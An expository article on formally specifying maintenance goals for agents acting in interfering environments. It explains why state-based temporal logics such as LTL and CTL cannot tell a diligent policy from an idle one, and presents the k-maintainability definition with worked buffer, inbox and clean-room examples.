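# Specifying maintenance goals when the environment interferes: what temporal logic leaves out

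## Agents, environments and temporal logic

A maintenance goal requires an agent to keep a condition true over time. An agent meets an achievement goal, such as delivering a parcel or solving a puzzle, by bringing a condition about once. The difference matters wherever something other than the agent can also change the world, because a condition the agent has brought about may not last.

Requests keep arriving in the inbox of a customer-service department, and an agent (a clerk or a program) keeps answering and clearing them. If the agent clears the inbox whenever it has the chance, most people would say that it keeps the inbox empty, even though the inbox often has something in it and may never be empty during a flood of requests. Baral, Eiter and colleagues (2008) give this example in *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*. They argue that the usual formulas of temporal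 logic, a standard formal language for goals that stretch over time, cannot capture what this agent does right, because they describe the states of the world but not who changed them. Nakamura, Baral and Bjäreland (2000) had already set out a first version of the argument and the model behind it in *Maintainability*.

### The system model

Baral and colleagues start from a finite set S of states and a finite set Act of actions. Some of the actions belong to the agent. The others are environment actions, changes of state that the agent does not choose; the literature also calls them exogenous actions. Two functions complete the system:

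- poss(s) is the set of actions that are possible in state s.
- Φ(s, a) is the set of states that may follow when action a occurs in state s.

Φ yields a set because an action may have more than one possible outcome. For example, a reply to a customer may close the request or bring a follow-up question, so the set for that state and action has two members. The model assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. The system is deterministic if no action in any state has more than one possible outcome.

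Another function, exo, specifies which environment actions may occur in each state. The modeler defines exo, and so decides which disturbances the agent has to take into account.

A policy K, which the sources also call a control, is a rule that assigns to a state s one agent action K(s) from those possible there. It has no memory, so the agent does the same thing each time the world returns to the same state. A policy may leave some states without an action, and in those states the agent waits. Once the agent follows K, the only actions that can occur in s are K(s) and every environment action in exo(s). Whether the agent meets its goal depends on how this smaller system behaves.

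A run of the system is an infinite sequence of alternating states and actions, s₀, a₁, s₁, a₂, s₂, …, in which each action is possible in the state before it and each state is a permitted outcome of the action before it. We call this sequence a labelled trace because it records which action caused each step. Removing the actions leaves a trace, s₀, s₁, s₂, ….

The definition allows one action per step, assuming that time is fine-grained enough that no two actions coincide. The agent and the environment do not have to take turns, as they often do in game-theoretic models. Baral and colleagues drop that requirement because, they argue, the real world has no arbiter to enforce it. Forty requests may therefore reach the inbox between two of the agent's replies. If the inbox had no size limit, requests could arrive forever and the agent would never get to act.

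### The two-buffer system

Another example from Baral and colleagues has two buffers, each with room for three objects. Objects arrive in buffer 1 outside the agent's control. The agent moves them to buffer 2 and processes them there, after which they disappear. Buffer 1 corresponds to the inbox and buffer 2 to the desk. A program that keeps a public upload folder clean by moving submitted files elsewhere has the same structure.

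A state is a pair ⟨i, j⟩, with i objects in buffer 1 and j in buffer 2. Each number runs from 0 to 3, so there are 16 states. There are four actions, all deterministic:

| Action | Whose | New state | Possible when |
|---|---|---|---|
| M12 (move from buffer 1 to buffer 2) | agent | ⟨i−1, j+1⟩ | i ≥ 1 and j ≤ 2 |
| M21 (move back) | agent | ⟨i+1, j−1⟩ | i ≤ 2 and j ≥ 1 |
| Proc (process an object in buffer 2) | agent | ⟨i, j−1⟩ | j ≥ 1 |
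| Ins (insert an object into buffer 1) | environment | ⟨i+1, j⟩ | i ≤ 2 |

The goal is for buffer 1 to be empty. We call this condition f. The set E of desired states contains the states in which f holds: ⟨0,0⟩, ⟨0,1⟩, ⟨0,2⟩ and ⟨0,3⟩.

The natural policy, Kb, assigns M12, which moves an object from buffer 1 to buffer 2, whenever buffer 1 has something in it and buffer 2 has room. It assigns Proc, which processes an object, if buffer 2 is full, or if buffer 1 is empty and buffer 2 is not. In ⟨0,0⟩, where both buffers are empty, it assigns no action. Kb never uses M21, because that only moves objects back to buffer 1.

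If the world starts in ⟨0,0⟩ and the agent follows Kb, all sixteen states can arise, including ⟨3,3⟩, where both buffers are full. The agent can fill buffer 2 to any level by moving objects across as they arrive, and insertions can then fill buffer 1 to any level before the agent acts again. The closure of a set of starting states is the set of states that can arise from them, and a policy has to cope with every state in the closure, however carefully the agent has acted so far.

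Each of the four actions in the example changes the two counts differently, so an observer can work out which action occurred by seeing both counts before and after a step, but not by seeing only whether buffer 1 is empty. How much a formula reveals about causes therefore depends on which facts about the state it may mention.

### Formulas about traces

Linear temporal logic, or LTL, is the most widely used temporal logic in computer science. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Temporal Logic* traces it to a 1977 paper by Amir Pnueli. It treats time as a single line of discrete moments, and each of its formulas is true or false of a trace at a given position. A plain proposition such as f is true at position j when it holds in the state sⱼ. Four operators then build longer formulas, here with φ and ψ standing for any formulas:

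- ○φ ("next") is true at j when φ is true at j+1. If the first step of a trace is an insertion into an empty buffer 1, then ○¬f is true at the start.
- □φ ("always") is true at j when φ is true at j and at every later position. □f is true at the start only if buffer 1 never holds anything.
- ◇φ ("eventually") is true at j when φ is true at j or at some later position. ◇f is true if buffer 1 is empty now or will be at some time.
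- φ U ψ ("until") is true at j when ψ is true at some position k, no earlier than j, and φ is true at every position from j up to but not including k. "I will keep trying until I succeed" becomes try U succeed.

Philosophers often prefer a version in which "eventually" excludes the present moment. Computer scientists usually include it, and so do the definitions above.

When the operators are combined, their order matters. □◇f means that at every position f holds then or later, so f holds infinitely often. It allows f to become false as long as f always becomes true again. ◇□f is much stronger, because it requires f to hold at every position from some point on. □(p → ◇q) is the usual way to require a response, for instance that every request eventually gets an answer.

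The statements so far are about one trace. A system satisfies an LTL formula when all its traces do. For a formula □f, where f is a condition on states, it is enough to check the closure. In the textbook *Principles of Model Checking*, Baier and Katoen (2008) call such a condition an invariant and show that a system satisfies it exactly when f is true in every reachable state. "Buffer 1 is empty" is not an invariant of the two-buffer system under any policy, because one insertion makes it false.

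Branching-time logics can express that a good outcome is possible, which is a weaker claim than that it happens on every trace. They add two path quantifiers, A ("on all paths") and E ("on some path"), where a path is an infinite sequence of states. (In this literature, E before a formula is the quantifier, and E on its own is the set of desired states.) Under Kb, E□◇f is true in ⟨0,0⟩ because an object arrives, the agent moves it, processes it and returns to ⟨0,0⟩, and this cycle can repeat forever. A□◇f would require f to hold infinitely often on every path.

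The best-known branching-time logics are CTL and CTL\*. CTL requires each temporal operator to come directly after a quantifier. CTL\* lifts this restriction, so □◇f can follow a single E. It also allows formulas such as E(□◇a ∧ □◇c), which Könighofer (2025) uses in a lecture to express that a robot can follow some route on which it visits both place A and place C infinitely often.

The quantifiers let branching-time logic express properties that LTL cannot. Baier and Katoen compare two drinks machines. After a customer pays, the first machine can still deliver either soda or beer. The second blocks one of its two buttons as soon as the customer pays, leaving only one drink available. Both machines produce the same traces, an alternation of payments and drinks, so no LTL formula can distinguish them. A branching-time formula can, by requiring that both drinks still be possible one step after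 payment: A□(pay → A○(E○soda ∧ E○beer)).

Neither kind of logic, in its standard form, refers to actions. The definitions of the operators mention states and positions but never the action between two states, and the path quantifiers range over sequences of states. This simplification is deliberate. Baier and Katoen distinguish a state-based approach to analysing systems, which "abstracts from actions", from an action-based one, and the usual semantics of LTL is state-based. In lecture slides from RWTH Aachen, actions are used to model how components interact and to specify fairness assumptions, while state labels are used to specify properties. *Complete Certificates for Temporal Specifications on Stochastic Differential Equations* (2026) still follows the state-based convention, interpreting LTL "in the standard way" on infinite words whose letters are sets of propositions.

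For many purposes, it doesn't matter that a trace omits who caused each change. Checking whether two trains can ever occupy the same stretch of track doesn't require knowing who moved them. In the inbox, though, a request may vanish because the agent answered it or because the customer withdrew it. If the resulting states are the same, the two histories have the same trace and satisfy the same LTL formulas. Nakamura and colleagues point out that none of the usual operators distinguishes the agent's transitions from the environment's.

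### Stability and stabilizability

Control theorists had a notion of maintenance before planning researchers did. They study discrete event dynamic systems, such as factory lines and communication networks, in which the state changes only when a discrete event occurs. Ozveren and Willsky (1989), in *Output Stabilizability of Discrete Event Dynamic Systems*, call such a system stable with respect to a set E of states if all its trajectories go through E infinitely often. They add that the property might more correctly be called resiliency or error recovery, and these names fit because the system may leave E but always comes back. The standard reference is Özveren, Willsky and Antsaklis (1991), *Stability and stabilizability of discrete event dynamic systems*, from which Nakamura and colleagues adapted their definition.

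Baral and colleagues call a single state s stable with respect to E if every trace that starts in s visits E infinitely often. When E is the set of states in which f holds, this is the same as requiring □◇f of every trace from s. If □◇f is true of a trace, then f holds at some position j₀. Since ◇f is also true at j₀+1, f holds again at some later position j₁, and so on without end, so the trace visits E infinitely often. Conversely, if a trace visits E infinitely often, then every position is followed by another visit to E, so ◇f is true at every position and □◇f is true of the trace.

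Ozveren and Willsky note that a finite system is stable exactly when it has no cycle that avoids E. If such a cycle is reachable, the world can go round it forever without visiting E. Otherwise, a trace cannot repeat a state while it is outside E, so it must re-enter E within as many steps as the system has states. Visiting E infinitely often therefore implies a time limit on each return when the system is finite, although the formula □◇f does not state one.

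Stability is a property of a given system, while stabilizability also depends on what the agent can do. A state s is stabilizable with respect to E if some policy K makes s stable in the system that results when the agent follows K and the environment also acts. Ozveren and Willsky's controller enables or disables events, whereas the agent in the adapted version picks one action per state. A set of starting states is stabilizable only if a single policy works for all of them.

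The definition also requires aliveness, meaning that from s the world must never reach a state in which no action at all is possible. Without this condition, an agent could satisfy the definition just because the system stops. Suppose the agent in the two-buffer system never acts. Starting from ⟨0,0⟩, three insertions fill buffer 1, a fourth is impossible, and everything stops. The system then has no infinite traces, so it is trivially true that all of them visit E infinitely often.

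Under the weaker goal that buffer 1 hold at most two objects, ⟨0,0⟩ is stabilizable, as the policy Kb shows. The only undesired states are those in which buffer 1 is full. No insertion can occur in these states, so the agent is certain to act next. From ⟨3,0⟩, ⟨3,1⟩ or ⟨3,2⟩, one move restores the condition. From ⟨3,3⟩, the agent must first process an object to make room and then move one, so two steps are always enough.

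With the original goal, an empty buffer 1, the agent has no such protection. Baral and colleagues show a run under Kb that starts in ⟨0,0⟩, reaches ⟨1,2⟩ after a few steps, and then repeats a cycle of three actions. An insertion leads to ⟨2,2⟩, the agent moves an object to reach ⟨1,3⟩, and it then processes an object to return to ⟨1,2⟩. The agent performs two of the three actions in each round, yet buffer 1 is never empty again. A better policy would not help, because no agent action takes more than one object out of buffer 1, and the environment can insert a new object whenever exactly one is left. The state ⟨0,0⟩ is therefore not stabilizable with respect to E, and neither Kb nor any other policy that keeps the system running satisfies the specification □◇f.

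## Why formulas about states cannot tell trying from not trying

Someone who asks an agent to keep buffer 1 empty wants a specification that is true of a diligent agent, which restores f whenever the environment gives it enough time, and false of an idle agent, which never tries. Baral and colleagues hold that, in general, no formula of standard temporal logic distinguishes the two. They start from the two obvious candidates, □f and □◇f. Research on planning offers a third, AG EF f, which comes closer but still fails.

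### "Always f" and "always eventually f"

□f is the usual way to write a maintenance goal. *The Planning Spectrum* (Pistore and Vardi, 2007) gives it as the LTL form of "maintain", next to ◇f for "reach". In the two-buffer system, the first insertion makes □f false, whatever the policy. Baral and colleagues also object more generally that maintaining something means putting it back in shape after it has gone out of shape, whereas □f requires that it never go out of shape. The dispute is about conditions that the environment can break. □f does suit conditions that an agent can protect completely, and Baral himself used it in other work.

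The policy Kb fails even the weaker formula □◇f, because the system can cycle forever through ⟨1,2⟩, ⟨2,2⟩ and ⟨1,3⟩. Two of every three steps in this cycle are the agent's, and both are useful. An agent that does nothing also fails the formula. The system halts in ⟨3,0⟩ once buffer 1 is full, and Baral and colleagues handle such a halt by adding a dummy environment action that leaves the state unchanged, so the trace repeats ⟨3,0⟩ forever. Because □◇f is false of both this agent and Kb, it gives no reason to prefer either.

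The formula can also fail because the agent never gets a turn. Nakamura and colleagues describe a five-state system with one state from which the agent can move directly into E. An environment event that leaves the state unchanged can also occur there, and it can repeat forever. A guarantee that the agent eventually acts would be enough here, because the agent needs only one turn to reach E. The same guarantee would not help Kb, which acts infinitely often in the cycle but has its action undone each time.

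The examples in the two papers are meant to show that people do not judge maintenance by such traces. The most detailed example concerns active databases, which contain triggers, rules that automatically make further changes after an update. Nakamura and colleagues take a table of employees, each with a department, and a table of departments, each with a manager. The data are consistent if every employee's department exists and every department's manager is an employee of that department. When someone deletes an employee who manages a department, the second condition fails. A trigger then deletes the department and the records of everyone else in it. This repair is drastic, but it makes the tables consistent again. If outside updates arrive in a continuous stream, the triggers may never catch up, and then □◇f is false, where f means that the data are consistent. Baral and colleagues compare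 such a stream to a denial-of-service attack and say that the triggers are not at fault.

Nakamura and colleagues point out that real database systems block outside updates until the triggers have finished. The formula □◇f can then be true of the database as a whole, but it is still the wrong test for the triggers alone, because their designer wants to know whether they will restore consistency once the updates pause.

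In the other examples, too, interference can keep an agent from its goal. A cleaner cannot be faulted for a dirty room if the room's users keep sending the cleaner away. A program that works through a queue of commands may never empty it if commands keep coming. A mobile robot's goal is to have no obstacle in front of it, but a "belligerent adversary" keeps putting one there. Baral and colleagues would prefer the robot to take a path without such an adversary, and they accept a path with one only if there is no other. So the robot's diligence includes choosing a path that avoids interference where possible, as well as repairing the damage afterwards.

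### When someone else does the work

□◇f is also too weak. Suppose a clerk never touches the inbox, but a colleague clears each request before the next one arrives. The colleague is part of the environment, since the clerk does not choose what the colleague does. The inbox alternates between empty and not empty forever, so □◇f is true without any action by the clerk.

If a customer doesn't care who clears the inbox, □◇f states the customer's wish correctly and the clerk is an unnecessary expense. The difference between trying and not trying matters when the formula is used to choose or judge an agent, because the clerk looks as good as a diligent one until the colleague goes on holiday.

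A similar problem occurs in hardware verification. *Robust Vacuity for Branching Temporal Logic* (Gurfinkel and Chechik, 2010) discusses the requirement that an acknowledgment eventually follow every request. A design meets it trivially if the environment never sends a request. The paper cites researchers at IBM's Haifa laboratory, who reported that about 20% of specifications typically pass trivially when engineers first verify a new design. The simplest test for this replaces part of the formula and checks whether the result can change. That test would not expose the idle clerk. Replacing f in □◇f with a condition that is never true makes the formula false, so the test shows that f affects the result. It cannot show that the clerk has no effect, because the formula does not mention the clerk.

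Nakamura and colleagues missed this weakness in 2000, when they stated as a proposition that whenever a set of states is stabilizable, the agent can also reach E from it by its own actions if nobody interferes. Their proof counts the steps in a trajectory that leads to E, but some of those steps may be the environment's. A clerk without permission to delete anything is a counterexample if the colleague has permission and always uses it. By 2008 Baral and colleagues, including all three who wrote the earlier paper, recognised that a system can be stabilizable even when the agent cannot reach E alone because every route into E needs an environment action.

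### "Recovery is always possible"

A better candidate comes from planning with actions that have uncertain outcomes. A robot that tries to pick up an object may drop it, and no plan can guarantee success if the object slips every time. Planners often settle for a strong cyclic plan, in which the robot in effect keeps trying until it succeeds. In Pistore and Vardi's definition, every partial execution of such a plan can be extended to one that reaches the goal. The plan may run forever without success, but only if the action keeps failing. D'Ippolito, Rodríguez and Sardina call strong cyclic plans arguably the standard kind of solution in this branch of planning, and they credit Daniele, Traverso and Vardi with first characterizing them in CTL.

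For a condition f, the corresponding formula is A□E◇f, usually written AG EF f, with G for □ and F for ◇. It is true if, from every reachable state, some path leads to a state where f holds.

In the two-buffer system, AG EF f is correctly true under Kb and false for the idle agent. Under Kb, the agent can empty buffer 1 from any of the sixteen states if no insertion intervenes, and a run of steps without insertions is possible. The idle agent cannot leave ⟨3,0⟩. AG EF f is also true for diligent agents in every other system, because if an agent restores f whenever the environment does not interfere, the run without interference is a path to f.

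The problem is that the quantifier E requires only that a path exist, whether or not the agent brings it about. AG EF f is therefore true of the idle clerk with the busy colleague, even if the colleague is unreliable. The formula holds as long as, whenever the inbox has something in it, the colleague might clear it at some point.

A related problem arises if the formula is evaluated over every action the agent could take, rather than only those its policy selects. In *Goal specification in presence of non-deterministic actions*, Baral and Zhao describe an agent that can either take a route that may lead to a condition p or step into a dead end. E◇p is true at the start even if the agent's policy is to take the dead end, because the other route exists. They therefore add two quantifiers, Eπ and Aπ, which range only over paths that agree with the policy π, and write the goal of trying to reach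 p as Aπ□Eπ◇p. This formula depends on what the agent does, but it does not help with the clerk if the model treats the colleague's intervention as one possible outcome of the clerk's waiting, because a path on which the colleague clears the inbox then agrees with the clerk's policy.

Baral and colleagues see strong cyclic planning as another attempt to distinguish an agent that tries from one that does not. They say the difference from their approach is that strong cyclic planning treats interference as uncertainty about the outcome of the agent's own action, while their model has separate environment actions.

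### A proof with two states

The three formulas fail for the same reason, and a very small system is enough to prove that every other formula about states fails too. The system is a room that is either clean or dirty, and f is the condition that it is clean. The environment, meaning everyone who uses the room, can dirty a clean room, keep a dirty room dirty by continuing to use it, or clean a dirty room. The agent can clean a dirty room or wait. Waiting counts as an action that takes one step and leaves the room as it was.

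Policy A cleans a dirty room and waits in a clean one. Policy B always waits. The four conceivable steps come about as follows:

| Step | Under policy A | Under policy B |
|---|---|---|
| clean → clean | the agent waits | the agent waits |
| clean → dirty | the environment dirties the room | the environment dirties the room |
| dirty → clean | the agent or the environment cleans | the environment cleans |
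| dirty → dirty | the environment keeps the room dirty | the agent waits, or the environment keeps the room dirty |

All four steps are possible under both policies, so every infinite sequence of "clean" and "dirty" is a trace under both A and B. Because the two sets of traces are equal, every LTL formula that is true under one policy is true under the other.

The same holds for CTL and CTL\*. The standard semantics evaluates their formulas on a Kripke structure, which Gurfinkel and Chechik define as a set of states, an initial state, a relation R that specifies which state can follow which, and a labelling that specifies which propositions are true in each state. The structure does not include actions. Policies A and B produce the same states, relation R and labels, so with the same initial state they produce the same structure, and every formula has the same truth value for both.

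Induction on the length of formulas shows that every formula has the same value under both policies. A proposition has the same value because the labels agree. "Not" and "and" preserve this agreement. The temporal operators depend only on later positions of a path, and the quantifiers A and E range over the same paths under both policies.

Yet the two policies differ in exactly the behavior that a maintenance goal is meant to specify. Suppose the room is dirty and the environment does nothing for one step. The room is now clean under A, but under B it stays dirty for as long as the environment does nothing. A formula that expressed "the agent restores f when left alone" would have to be true under A and false under B, and no such formula exists.

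The formula A□(¬f → E○f) requires that whenever the room is dirty, it can be clean one step later. This is true under B as well as A, because the environment might clean the room, so the formula does not capture what A in particular does well.

Giving the agent a memory does not change this result. Gurfinkel and Chechik state a theorem, due to Browne and colleagues in 1988, that bisimilar structures satisfy the same CTL\* formulas. Two structures are bisimilar if their states can be paired, starting with the initial states, so that paired states have the same labels and every step from one can be matched by a step from the other into another pair. An agent that cleans only every tenth time it finds the room dirty has a structure with extra states to hold the count, but from each of them the room can be clean or dirty next, just as in the original two-state structure. Pairing states by the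 condition of the room is therefore a bisimulation, so this agent satisfies the same formulas as A and B.

The proof depends on an environment that can both help and obstruct. If the environment could not clean, a dirty room would stay dirty forever under B, and AG EF f would be true only under A. If it could not keep a dirty room dirty, A would guarantee a clean room one step after every dirty one, and □(¬f → ○f) would be true only under A. So formulas about states can separate diligent agents from idle ones in some systems, as AG EF f does with the two buffers. The proof rules out a formula that separates them in all systems, which a general definition of maintenance would need.

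There can be a reason to prefer one of two policies that allow the same traces, because the set of traces shows what can happen but not how often. Suppose, going beyond the model, that the agent and the environment are equally likely to take each step, and that the environment always dirties a clean room and cleans a dirty one one time in ten. Under A, a dirty room becomes clean with probability 0.5 + 0.05 = 0.55 at each step, and a clean room becomes dirty with probability 0.5. In the long run the room is clean 0.55/1.05 of the time, or about 52%. Under B, which has the same state graph, a dirty room becomes clean with probability only 0.05, and the room is clean about 9% of the time.

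Baral and Zhao (2006) give a proof on the same pattern in *Goal Specification, Non-determinism and Quantifying over Policies*. They compare two domains, each with a state s₁ where p is false and a state s₂ where p is true. In both, an action a₂ may take the agent from s₁ to s₂ or leave it in s₁. One domain also has an action a₁ that always leads from s₁ to s₂. An agent that relies on a₂ is doing its best in the domain without a₁, but not in the domain with it. But a₁ adds no new transition between states, because a₂ can already lead from s₁ to s₂. Induction on the depth of formulas then shows that every formula of π-CTL\*, the logic with the quantifiers Eπ and Aπ, has the same value in both domains.

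The clean-room proof compares different policies in the same environment. Baral and Zhao instead compare cases in which the agent follows the same policy but has different alternatives available. Their result therefore concerns a different sense of trying, in which an agent has to use the best means it has. It also relies on a judgement about which agent intuitively meets the goal, as they acknowledge. The clean-room proof relies less on intuition, because "clean after one undisturbed step" is an exact condition. Baral and Zhao attribute the lack of such goals in temporal logic to its origin in the specification of programs, since nobody requires a program to try its best to sort a list.

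### What the proof covers

The proof applies to LTL, CTL and every other logic whose formulas depend only on the unlabelled state graph, however powerful its operators. For example, *Bounded Situation Calculus Action Theories* (2015) uses a version of the mu-calculus, a logic with fixed-point operators. Its models have a transition from one state to another if some action leads from the first to the second, and the transitions "do not carry any information about the corresponding triggering action". Making the goal conditional on an assumption about the environment does not help either if the assumption also mentions only whether the room is clean or dirty.

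Sakçak, Shell and O'Kane (2025), in *Limits of specifiability for sensor-based robotic planning tasks*, give a general test for this kind of loss. A complete trace records a robot's states, actions and observations, and a task is a set T of complete traces. A condenser c is a function that maps each complete trace to something else, usually with less information. The task is well-posed under c if c⁻¹(c(T)) = T, which means that no complete trace outside T condenses to the same result as a trace in T. An LTL formula about states can specify only tasks that are well-posed under the condenser that discards actions and observations. Visiting a goal region infinitely often is one of their examples of such a task.

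The same test applies to the labelled traces of the clean room. Let T be the set of traces on which every step the agent takes in a dirty room leaves it clean. A trace on which the environment takes every step and keeps the room dirty forever belongs to T, since the agent never gets a step. A trace on which the room stays dirty forever because the agent waits at every step does not belong to T. Without the actions, both traces become the sequence dirty, dirty, dirty, …, so T is not well-posed.

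In the two-buffer system, a formula about states can still identify who acted if it mentions both counts. In the clean room, it cannot, because the room looks the same whoever cleaned it. A modeler could change that by adding a fact about the last step to the state, and then the two policies would no longer produce the same graph.

The proof does not cover logics that refer to action labels. Baral and colleagues concede in a footnote that temporal logic can express maintenance once the model distinguishes the causes of transitions, and Nakamura and colleagues allow that a 1994 book by Munindar Singh may already contain a logic that does so. *State/event based versus purely Action or State based Logics* (2013) compares the main options: CTL\* for labelled states, its counterpart ACTL\* for labelled transitions, and structures with both kinds of label.

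*Action versus state based logics for transition systems* (1990) proves that a temporal logic based on actions has essentially the same power as CTL\*, using translations in both directions that preserve truth. This is compatible with the clean-room proof, because such a translation has to carry the facts about actions over into the state graph, and the clean-room graph omits them. Formulas about that graph therefore cannot tell trying from not trying, and adding new temporal operators would not change this.

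The proof also does not apply to some uses of the quantifiers of π-CTL\*. In Baral and Zhao's first paper, a formula depends on two relations. R includes every step that the agent or the environment could cause, and Rπ includes only the steps that result from the agent's policy. If the modeler leaves the environment's actions out of Rπ, then Rπ in effect labels the agent's steps. From a dirty room, Rπ then leads to a clean room under A and back to a dirty one under B, so Aπ◇f is true of the dirty room under A and false under B.

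*General agents contain world models* (2025) states goals in LTL but includes the agent's actions in them, defining a goal state as a set of pairs of an environment state and an action. With goals defined this way, "whenever the room is dirty, the agent cleans" is true of A and false of B. But whoever sets the goal must name the right action in advance. For the two buffers, they would already have to know when to move an object and when to process one, which is what a policy is supposed to determine.

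The table compares the candidates in cases that start with an empty buffer, an empty inbox or a clean room. "True" for an LTL formula means true of every trace. In the last column, "left alone" means that the environment, including any colleagues, does nothing.

| Agent | □f | □◇f | AG EF f | Restores f when left alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two buffers, policy Kb | false | false | true | yes |
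| Two buffers, idle agent | false | false | false | no |
| Inbox, idle clerk with a reliable colleague | false | true | true | no |
| Clean room, policy A | false | false | true | yes |
| Clean room, policy B | false | false | true | no |

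## First answer: require recovery when the environment leaves the agent alone

A diligent agent and an idle one behave differently when the environment stops interfering. Nakamura and colleagues based a definition on that difference in 2000, and Baral and colleagues revised it in 2008. Roughly, an agent k-maintains a condition f if, from any situation it reaches, it can make f true within k steps without interference. Those k consecutive steps, all taken by the agent, form a window of non-interference.

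### Closure and unfolding

The exact definition needs two sets. One is the closure, already used for the two buffers. The other is the unfolding, which contains what can happen from a state in the closure when only the agent acts.

- The closure of a set S of starting states under a policy K is the smallest set that contains S and that no step can leave. If s is in the closure, so is every possible outcome of K(s) and of every environment action in exo(s).
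- The unfolding Unfoldₖ(s) is the set of all sequences of states that start in s and follow K alone. Each sequence stops after k steps, or earlier if it reaches a state where K assigns no action.

The policy K k-maintains S with respect to E if, for every state s in the closure, every sequence in Unfoldₖ(s) contains a state in E. S is k-maintainable if some policy k-maintains it, and maintainable if it is k-maintainable for some k.

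The definition separates the two policies in the clean room, which no formula about states could do. The closure contains both "clean" and "dirty" under either policy. Under policy A, the unfolding from "dirty" reaches "clean" in one step, so A 1-maintains a clean room. Under policy B, the unfolding never leaves "dirty", so B fails for every k. The value of k also measures how slow an agent is, so the agent that cleans only every tenth time it finds the room dirty passes with k = 10, provided the state includes its count.

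An abstract six-state example from Baral and colleagues shows why the closure matters. It can be read as a road map. The agent can reach its destination in three steps by a long road or in two by a short one, but halfway along the short road the environment can push it into a ditch with no way out. A policy that takes the short road has the ditch in its closure, and the unfolding from the ditch never reaches the destination, so the policy fails for every k, even though an undisturbed agent would arrive sooner. The policy that takes the long road succeeds with k = 3. If the environment can also push the agent from the long road onto the short one, no policy works. Adding a way out of the ditch, either to the destination or back to the short road, makes the goal 3-maintainable again.

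In their 2004 conference paper *A Polynomial-time Algorithm for Constructing k-Maintainable Policies*, Baral and Eiter show the same failure without the extra push. In their version, the agent's own step along the long road may go wrong and leave the agent on the short road.

The definition makes no allowance for bad luck with the agent's own actions, because every sequence in the unfolding has to meet E. Take a robot whose grip may slip whenever it tries to pick something up. If the modeler treats slipping as a possible outcome of gripping, no k is large enough, because one sequence consists only of slips. If the slip is instead an environment action, gripping succeeds whenever the environment does nothing, and k = 1. Whether the robot can satisfy the definition therefore depends on how the modeler classifies a slip. Baral and colleagues note that when there are no environment actions, their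 maintaining policies correspond to strong plans, which guarantee success, rather than to the less strict strong cyclic plans.

When k = 0, the agent gets no steps, so every state in the closure must already be in E. Baral and Eiter point out that this is possible exactly when the world starts in E and no environment action leads out of it. The agent then never has to act, and □f is true. The formula □f, which was too strong for the inbox, is therefore the limiting case in which nothing needs repair.

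### What an interruption does

Suppose the environment acts when the agent is four steps into a six-step repair. The agent may now be further from E than before, and it needs a new window of undisturbed steps. The definition still holds because the state after the interruption is also in the closure, so the policy must reach E within k undisturbed steps from there too.

The table illustrates the effect in the two-buffer system. It gives the number of undisturbed steps that the policy Kb needs to empty buffer 1 from each of the sixteen states.

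| Objects in buffer 1 | Buffer 2 holds 0 | Buffer 2 holds 1 | Buffer 2 holds 2 | Buffer 2 holds 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
| 3 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 |

Outside E, each step the agent takes lowers the number by one. Each insertion raises it by one or two, depending on how full the buffers are. In the endless cycle through ⟨1,2⟩, ⟨2,2⟩ and ⟨1,3⟩, the number goes from 1 to 3, then to 2, then back to 1. The agent reverses the whole increase, but the next insertion arrives when the agent is one step from success.

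### Six steps and nine steps

The worst state is ⟨3,3⟩, where both buffers are full. Baral and colleagues describe one way to recover from it in six steps. The agent processes three objects to reach ⟨3,0⟩, then moves three across to reach ⟨0,3⟩. Kb alternates between processing and moving and also takes six steps. Three more steps of processing lead to ⟨0,0⟩, so the agent needs nine steps to empty both buffers. If each buffer had room for n objects, the same reasoning would give 2n and 3n steps.

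There is no quicker way out of ⟨3,3⟩. Clearing buffer 1 takes three moves, and buffer 2 has no room for those objects until the agent has processed three others.

A policy that never lets ⟨3,3⟩ arise does not necessarily recover faster. Suppose the agent always processes what is in buffer 2 before moving anything else there. Starting from ⟨0,0⟩, buffer 2 then never holds more than one object, and the closure shrinks from sixteen states to eight. The worst of these is ⟨3,1⟩, from which the policy needs six steps because the agent must process an object before each move.

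No policy can guarantee fewer than six, even if the world starts in ⟨0,0⟩. Let m be the largest number of objects that buffer 2 holds under a given policy. Insertions can fill buffer 1 while buffer 2 holds m objects, so ⟨3,m⟩ is in the closure. From there the agent has to move three objects without putting more than m in buffer 2, so it also has to process at least three.

The cautious policy does help if the goal is to empty both buffers, since it takes only seven steps from ⟨3,1⟩. Baral and colleagues' figure of nine applies when the world may start in any of the sixteen states. A policy thus affects k through both how fast the agent recovers and how bad things can get.

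### Maintainable but not stabilizable, and the reverse

When the goal is an empty buffer 1, ⟨0,0⟩ is 6-maintainable but not stabilizable. For the clerk who has a reliable colleague but no permission to delete requests, an empty inbox is stabilizable but not maintainable, because the clerk alone can never empty it.

All four combinations occur:

| System and goal | Stabilizable | Maintainable |
|---|---|---|
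| Two buffers, at most two objects in buffer 1 | yes | yes, k = 2 |
| Two buffers, buffer 1 empty | no | yes, k = 6 |
| Inbox empty, powerless clerk, reliable colleague | yes | no |
| Two buffers, buffer 1 empty and buffer 2 full | no | no |

The last goal fails because no agent action adds objects to the system. From ⟨0,0⟩, the agent can't reach ⟨0,3⟩ unless the environment adds three.

The proposition by Nakamura and colleagues that every stabilizable set is also maintainable needs only a small repair. If a policy makes the goal stabilizable and assigns an action in every state of the closure outside E, then the run in which the environment never acts is one of the traces that must visit E, so the agent can get there alone. The argument fails only where the policy has the agent wait for someone else to act. Baral and colleagues give a different condition, which often holds. If, for each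 environment action, the agent has an action with the same effect, then every stabilizable system is maintainable.

### Limiting the rate of requests

Database designers can often control when outside updates enter the system. In such cases, Nakamura and colleagues propose using k to limit how often these updates are admitted. If the system is k-maintainable and each step takes at most t units of time, a transaction mechanism can admit 1/(k·t) outside actions per unit of time. If k is six and each step takes five seconds, that is one outside action every thirty seconds. Conversely, a designer who has to accept m requests per unit of time can work out the largest allowable k and look for a policy that achieves it.

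This is an advantage over □◇f, which is false of the two buffers and doesn't help a designer. But the limit has to be a minimum gap between requests, not an average. Twenty insertions in ten minutes meet an average of one every thirty seconds, but if they come close together, they can keep buffer 1 occupied for several minutes.

The rule is also stricter than necessary. The six steps come from ⟨3,3⟩, which arises only when insertions pile up, and the limit prevents that. If buffer 1 is empty when an object arrives, Kb needs at most two steps to clear it, so a gap of ten seconds is enough once the agent has cleared any backlog. If a designer has to accept a request every fifteen seconds, the rule allows k = 3 at most, which no policy for the two buffers can achieve. The designer would therefore reject a requirement that Kb can meet.

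### An environment that never pauses

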